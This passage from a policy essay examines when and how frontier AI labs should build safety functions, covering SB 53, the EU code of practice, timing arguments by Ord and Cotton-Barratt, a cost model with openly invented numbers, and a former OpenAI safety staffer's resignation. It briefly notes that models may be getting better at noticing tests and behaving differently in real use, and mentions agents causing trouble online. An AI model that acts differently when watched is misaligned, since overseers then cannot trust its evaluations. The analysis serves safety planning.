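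SB 53 doesn't require a lab to have a safety team, keep it separate from research or give it a veto. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version within 30 days and explains why. Anthropic could therefore drop its promise to pause without breaking the law. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. By comparison, experts told Forlini that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the Hugging Face incident.

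The European Union asks for more independence. Its AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the most serious risks from their most capable models, and they can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Under the code, a company must assign a senior executive to support and monitor its risk management, and that executive can't also be responsible for research or product development. Someone must also assure the board or another independent body that the process works. The company must provide enough staff, money and computing power for this work.

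The rule on the senior executive addresses the weakness in Anthropic's decision to make its chief science officer responsible for scaling safely, though a lab could meet it by assigning the monitoring to someone else. It also comes closer than anything else in these laws to the Navy's separation of duties. But the executive only has to support and monitor, and the code doesn't give them the power to stop a model. Following the code is also voluntary, since a company may try to show in another way that it complies with the act.

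Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals from members of the US Congress that would go further. None had become law by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models do to other people.

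These proposals would mostly give power to the government rather than to a lab's own safety staff, but they could help those staff indirectly. A safety officer's warning that a model isn't ready is harder to ignore when a regulator may refuse the release than when only company policy supports the warning. Hartford's boiler inspectors had a similar advantage, because an owner who disregarded them lost his insurance.

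## How early should a frontier AI lab build its safety function?

AI labs face Collingridge's dilemma with each new kind of model, which is that a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows what harm it will do. A lab can easily keep its agents off the internet during training if it decides to before it builds its training systems around web access, but at that point it has no incident to justify the restriction. OpenAI imposed such a restriction only after its agents had caused trouble online.

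Collingridge advised favoring choices that are easy to reverse. That helps with designing a model, but a lab still has to decide when to hire safety staff and build tests, and it can do so too early or too late.

### Why start early, and why wait?

A lab can't assemble the skills and tests it needs in the week before a release. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, it needs biologists it can trust, a safe way to run the test, and an estimate of how far people would get without the model.

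A model's design also gets harder to change as work proceeds. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares how AI researchers and older industries use *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In aerospace and nuclear power, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and keep revising it until the system is retired. AI researchers mostly discuss safety cases as a way to justify releasing a finished model. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout development, not because it didn't crash in tests. A lab's equivalent decisions include whether to change a model's training so that it learns less about weapons, and whether to adopt a design that performs better but reasons in ways people can't follow. Safety staff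 who first see the model just before release are too late to influence either decision.

Barkett and colleagues add that safeguards are sturdier if companies build them before competitive pressure peaks. This seems plausible, because people find it easier to agree to a rule before they know whose product it will delay.

The main argument for waiting is that a lab that starts early may prepare for the wrong system. OpenAI's first safety team placed some of its hopes in browser games, which proved a poor tool. The biologists who wrote the recombinant DNA rules prepared for a hazard that never appeared. More recently, some people have argued for waiting because future AI systems may be able to do much of the safety research themselves.

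### Which work can wait?

The philosopher Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014) asks when people should do different kinds of work on dangers that could destroy humanity's future. His main reason for waiting is that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, which he calls *nearsightedness*. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer might learn that another danger mattered more, that they had picked the wrong part of the problem, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved it anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

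Other work is more valuable the earlier people do it. A group heading in the wrong direction gains more by changing course sooner. People who improve their skills early have longer to use them, and an hour spent recruiting might bring in a hundred hours of other people's work. Ord also mentions *serial depth*, meaning that some research has stages that must be finished in order. He was least sure about this argument, because the business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

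A lab should probably build the most general parts of its safety function first. Capable staff, a reporting line outside the research organization and the power to stop a training run are useful whatever the danger turns out to be, while a test for one kind of cyberattack may be obsolete in two years.

When Ord wrote, the median expert in a survey gave roughly human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040, so he recommended about a decade of mostly general preparation. OpenAI's first safety researchers did some quite specific work in 2017, and their method for learning from human feedback helped produce ChatGPT five years later. This one success suggests that a tenth may be too pessimistic for research on systems only a few years away, though it doesn't show that Ord's advice was wrong.

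Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, replied that uncertainty about when AI will arrive is itself a reason to do more specific work early. If it arrives late, many people will have had time to prepare. If it arrives soon, the only preparation will be what people are already doing, so each extra person matters more. He compared the value of work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with that of work aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years away:

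value of "soon" work ÷ value of "later" work = *p* × *n* × *r*

Here *p* is how likely the soon case is relative to the later one, *n* is how much better people can aim their work at the soon case, and *r* is how many times more work the later problem will eventually receive. We include *r* because we assume that the chance of solving a problem rises with the logarithm of the effort people put into it, which is reasonable when nobody knows roughly how hard the problem is. The eleventh researcher on a problem then adds about ten times as much as the hundred-and-first.

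Cotton-Barratt asked a few colleagues to estimate three factors. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3, so extra work on early arrival was about three times as valuable as extra work on later arrival. In a second model, where work done now attracts more work later, the same group's estimates made work on later arrival about one and a half times as valuable as work on early arrival. These numbers are very uncertain, and combining the group's most extreme estimates in the first model gives anything from about 0.1 to about 150. Cotton-Barratt took the results as weak support for more work on early arrival.

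Others have since argued for moving sooner. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* modeled when donors should spend and concluded that they should probably be spending more now. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord put his median date for AI that transforms the world at 2038, with an 80 percent chance that it arrives between 3 and 100 years from now. He thinks nobody can wait for this uncertainty to clear, because it probably won't clear until AI is already transforming the world. He therefore wants governments and academics to prepare for an early arrival more than its probability alone would justify.

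Ord also worries that people who already work on AI safety may have gone too far in this direction and neglected slow projects such as founding a research field. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* similarly argues that people can't always postpone preparing for a late arrival of advanced AI without losing something. One of its examples is building up AI safety research in China, which would probably take a long time.

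### Could later AI do the work?

*Which questions can't we punt* argues that people should generally leave a question for later if they can, because waiting longer will bring more and better thinking, even when AI is rapidly improving itself.

*“Endgame safety” for AGI* gives two reasons not to rely on last-minute safety work. The researchers will be in a hurry, because someone less careful may release a dangerous system if they don't act. Some research also takes years however many people work on it, especially when the researchers are still trying to work out what the problem is. AI systems may finish some of this research sooner, but other people will still need time to understand the new ideas and agree to act on them.

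*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* explains that AI could speed up both safety research and capabilities research. A lab that waits for automated safety research is betting that it will arrive before AI starts to speed up capabilities research, or not long after. OpenAI closed Superalignment, its attempt to automate alignment research, less than a year after starting it.

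A lab can prepare for automation without making that bet. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* distinguishes running procedures that people have designed, such as a standard set of tests, from doing research, including coming up with ideas. AI can already take over many of the procedures. For the research, a lab can start deciding which problems to hand over and how to check the answers. It will need experienced safety staff for that, so planning to use AI later is a poor reason to delay hiring them.

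### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a lab must choose a date by which its safety function will have staff, tests and safeguards ready for one dangerous capability. Nobody knows when the capability will arrive. Each year that the lab is ready before then costs it *c* in salaries and upkeep, and each year that it is late causes expected harm *h*.

Consider what happens if the lab moves the date back by a day. If the capability hasn't arrived by then, the lab saves a day's worth of *c*. If it has arrived, there is another day's worth of *h*. Let *F* be the probability that the capability has arrived by the chosen date. Another day's delay is worthwhile as long as the expected saving exceeds the expected harm:

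(1 − *F*) × *c* > *F* × *h*

As the date gets later, *F* rises, so the left side shrinks and the right side grows. The cheapest date is the one at which they are equal. Rearranging gives

*F* = *c* ÷ (*c* + *h*)

Shopkeepers can use the same formula to decide how much stock to order when they don't know how many customers will come.

Now suppose *c* is $50 million and *h* is $950 million. The lab should be ready by the date when the chance that the capability has arrived reaches 50 ÷ 1,000, or 5 percent. If the capability is equally likely to arrive at any time from month 12 to month 60, that date is 5 percent of the way through those 48 months, at month 14.4. If the safety function takes 18 months to build, the lab should have started 3.6 months ago.

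The total expected cost of this plan, including the small chance of being late, is about $95 million. The plan may look overcautious because the lab will probably be ready long before it needs to be, by almost 22 months on average. If the lab aimed instead for month 36, the middle of the range, it would save most of the upkeep but be late half the time, and its expected cost would be $500 million.

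The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Chance of arrival by the readiness date | Be ready by | Start building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 5% | Month 14.4 | 3.6 months ago |
| Harm is ten times larger | 0.5% | Month 12.3 | 5.7 months ago |
| Harm is ten times smaller | 34% | Month 28.6 | In 10.6 months |
| The capability could arrive from month 6 | 5% | Month 8.7 | 9.3 months ago |
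| Half the time, the preparation turns out to be useless | 10% | Month 16.6 | 1.4 months ago |
| Early work goes out of date, adding $150 million a year to *c* | 17% | Month 20.3 | In 2.3 months |

Nobody knows *h* very well, but that alone isn't a reason to wait. If the harm is equally likely to be $100 million or $1.8 billion a year, the average is still $950 million, and the best date is still month 14.4. A lab that instead averaged the best dates for the two figures, months 28 and 13.3, would be ready more than six months too late, because a delay costs much more if the higher figure is right. The best date does change if the harm depends on when the capability arrives. An early arrival may do more damage because the rest of the world is less prepared, which would make the best date earlier.

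The third row also shows that if nine-tenths of the harm would fall on other people, a lab that counts only its own losses would start building its safety function about 14 months later than it should. Laws that make a company pay for the damage it causes would reduce this delay.

How much wasted work affects the best starting date depends on why the work is wasted. If there is an even chance that the lab has prepared for the wrong danger, the best date moves by only about two months, because the preparation is still very valuable the other half of the time. But if the lab must keep rebuilding its tests as models change, starting early takes much more work, and the lab should wait a little. This extends Ord's point about nearsightedness by counting the wasted work. A lab can reduce that waste by first building the parts that don't go out of date.

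The model leaves out a great deal, including that a lab can build a safety function in stages and that a catastrophe may happen in an afternoon instead of causing steady harm each year. Its dollar figures are invented, so no real lab can use it to decide when to start. It is most useful for showing that the best start date depends heavily on how early the danger could plausibly arrive, and much less on when it probably will.

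### Waiting for a threshold

Safety frameworks that call for stronger protections only at a capability threshold avoid much of the nearsightedness problem, since the lab knows what the danger looks like by then. But if the lab in the example starts building protections only when a test shows the capability is present, it will be 18 months late no matter when the capability arrives. The expected harm would be about $1.4 billion, 15 times the total expected cost of the best plan.

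A lab can prevent that harm by pausing until it has built the protections, but it loses business during the pause. If the pause costs $450 million a year, the lab should be ready by month 16.8 and should have started building 1.2 months ago. A lab that really intends to pause therefore has a commercial reason to start early. A lab that gives up its promise to pause, as Anthropic did, loses some of this incentive, because much of the harm from being late falls on other people.

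A lab can also set an earlier threshold as a warning, but this works only if the lab can finish building the protections between the warning and the danger. If the protections take 18 months to build and the warning comes six months ahead, the lab would be a year late. When progress speeds up, the same gap in capability gives less warning, so a threshold that seemed early when the lab wrote its framework may turn out to be too late.

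OpenAI set its threshold for dangerous hacking ability long before Astra reached it, but not all of the protections were ready, so the company had to halt some of the work.

### The case for learning from use

OpenAI has defended a different approach, iterative deployment. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's reasoning. OpenAI used to expect human-level AI to arrive as a sudden jump from systems that could solve only toy problems. In that case, a lab could do little except rehearse for the jump, and it would treat its current systems with more caution than their abilities seemed to justify. OpenAI says it followed this reasoning when it withheld GPT-2. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.

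Gradual release is a good answer to Collingridge. A lab makes many small decisions instead of one large one in ignorance, and it learns from each while it can still change the next system. It is also less likely to prepare for the wrong danger, because its safety staff can study a system that exists. The public will try things that no test team would think of. OpenAI argues that gradual releases also give society time to adapt.

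Keeping models secret also has dangers. If a lab does this for five years and then releases a very powerful model, nobody outside the lab will have had any practice in dealing with it. The lab may also spend those years building elaborate safeguards against problems that don't exist.

But trial and error works only if people notice the errors, survive them, and learn something that still applies to the next model. It also doesn't help with harm before a release, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

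### Robinson's objection

On 3 October 2026 *The Atlantic* published an essay by David Robinson, who had just resigned from OpenAI's safety staff. He had helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches in three and a half years. He wrote that "the time for trial and error is over," according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

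Robinson accepted that OpenAI had done well by finding problems and improving its guardrails in response. But he objected that this method "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026).

Whether he is right depends partly on how fast a lab learns. If a serious failure of today's model would do $10 million of damage and has a one in five chance of happening, the expected harm is $2 million. Suppose each new generation triples the damage, but the lab learns enough to halve the chance of failure. Expected harm still rises by half each time, to $3 million and then $4.5 million. To stop it growing, the lab would have to cut the chance of failure by two-thirds with every generation. These averages are also less reassuring once a single failure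 could be too large to recover from.

Robinson wanted labs to work more like nuclear plants and airlines, with careful planning and several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do." He described his former colleagues as smart people who tried to make good choices, and blamed how quickly the company moved from one launch to the next.

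Layers of safeguards are a good idea, but they protect less than they seem to if they share a weakness. Suppose a lab has three safeguards and each misses one dangerous action in ten. If they fail independently, only one action in 1,000 gets past all three. But if something defeats all three together 2 percent of the time, about 21 in 1,000 get through, and a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would barely help. One possible shared weakness is that models might behave differently in tests than in real use. According to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, Robinson warned of this and said models are getting better at noticing when someone is testing them. If so, a lab could pass every test and still be wrong about its model's safety, or miss the moment when the model crosses a threshold in its safety framework.

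OpenAI told Reuters that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, pausing training or holding models back when necessary. The pauses in training are some evidence for this, as is a launch of Astra planned for the week of Robinson's essay, which Constantin reports OpenAI shelved because the model had failed the company's own safety tests. OpenAI therefore doesn't simply release models and wait for complaints. But a company that is willing to stop when it finds a problem can still be too slow to look for the next one, which is closer to Robinson's criticism.

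### Are reactors and airliners a fair comparison?

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI is not so new that people must reinvent safety from scratch. AUC is a measure of model performance, and the title refers to *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car safety. Disasters usually involve incentives, poor communication and constant hurry, whatever the technology. An accident can happen even when every part works as designed, because the danger lies in how the parts and the people interact.

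One of their examples is an AI system that chose which patients should get extra medical care. Its developers worried about bias early on, but they used each patient's past medical costs to measure how ill the patient was. Black patients in the United States had spent less on care than white patients with the same conditions, so the system underestimated their needs. The developers missed this because they didn't look closely enough at the health system that produced their data.

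Kroll and colleagues also claim that people usually knew about the hazards before the famous disasters and failed to act. This claim fits the O-rings and the Thresher's pipe joints well. If it is right, Collingridge's dilemma is less severe than it looks, and a lab would gain less information by waiting. But anyone who studies only disasters will miss the warnings that didn't come true, such as scientists' clear warning about recombinant DNA.

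Kroll and colleagues would probably not support all of Robinson's argument. Robinson might welcome their proposals that AI companies give safety staff senior roles and reward people who persistently look for problems. But he fears systems that could become smarter than people and escape human control, whereas they reject the concern about hypothetical AI that could destroy humanity because they think it distracts from harm that real systems are doing now. Both could support many of the same safeguards while disagreeing about their purpose.

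AI differs from the older industries in at least three ways. First, AI models are more general. SUBSAFE covers only flooding and recovery, whereas people use the same AI model to write software, give medical advice and run other programs, so nobody can list everything that might go wrong.

AI labs also work much faster. Robinson's 12 launches came about three and a half months apart on average. A lab releasing models at that pace would release about five in the 18 months it took to build the safety function in the earlier example. To write a full safety case for each one, the lab would have to slow down or reuse much of the previous case, and reusing it is risky if the new model behaves differently.

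The most important difference may be that the science is unsettled. Barkett and colleagues note that engineers could inspect an O-ring and measure how much of it had burned away, but it is often unclear whether an AI model's odd behavior is a warning. They think this makes their comparison less exact but the situation more worrying. A large enough AI failure might also be unrecoverable, or too confusing for investigators to learn much from. Robinson said the industry hasn't even defined alignment, which weakens his claim that other people know how to do the job. A nuclear engineer can teach a lab to plan for human error but can't tell it how to measure whether a model shares its makers' aims.

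The older industries didn't start with their present safeguards either. Britain formally introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues, eight years after a serious fire at its Windscale reactor. Kroll and colleagues quote an aviation saying that "checklists are written in blood". Robinson is therefore asking labs to adopt what others learned by trial and error before they have gone through their own. That is sensible for lessons about organizations, such as separating the people who can stop a project from those who must finish it on time, because these lessons don't depend on how the technology works.

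For the technical questions, the early years of nuclear power may be a better guide than a modern plant. The Reactor Safeguard Committee relied heavily on keeping reactors far from people, and a lab that can't measure how safe a model is can similarly keep it away from the internet and other people's computers. But isolation limits a model's usefulness more than a reactor's, because a reactor can supply a city from a distance, while most of a model's customers want it connected to the systems they use.
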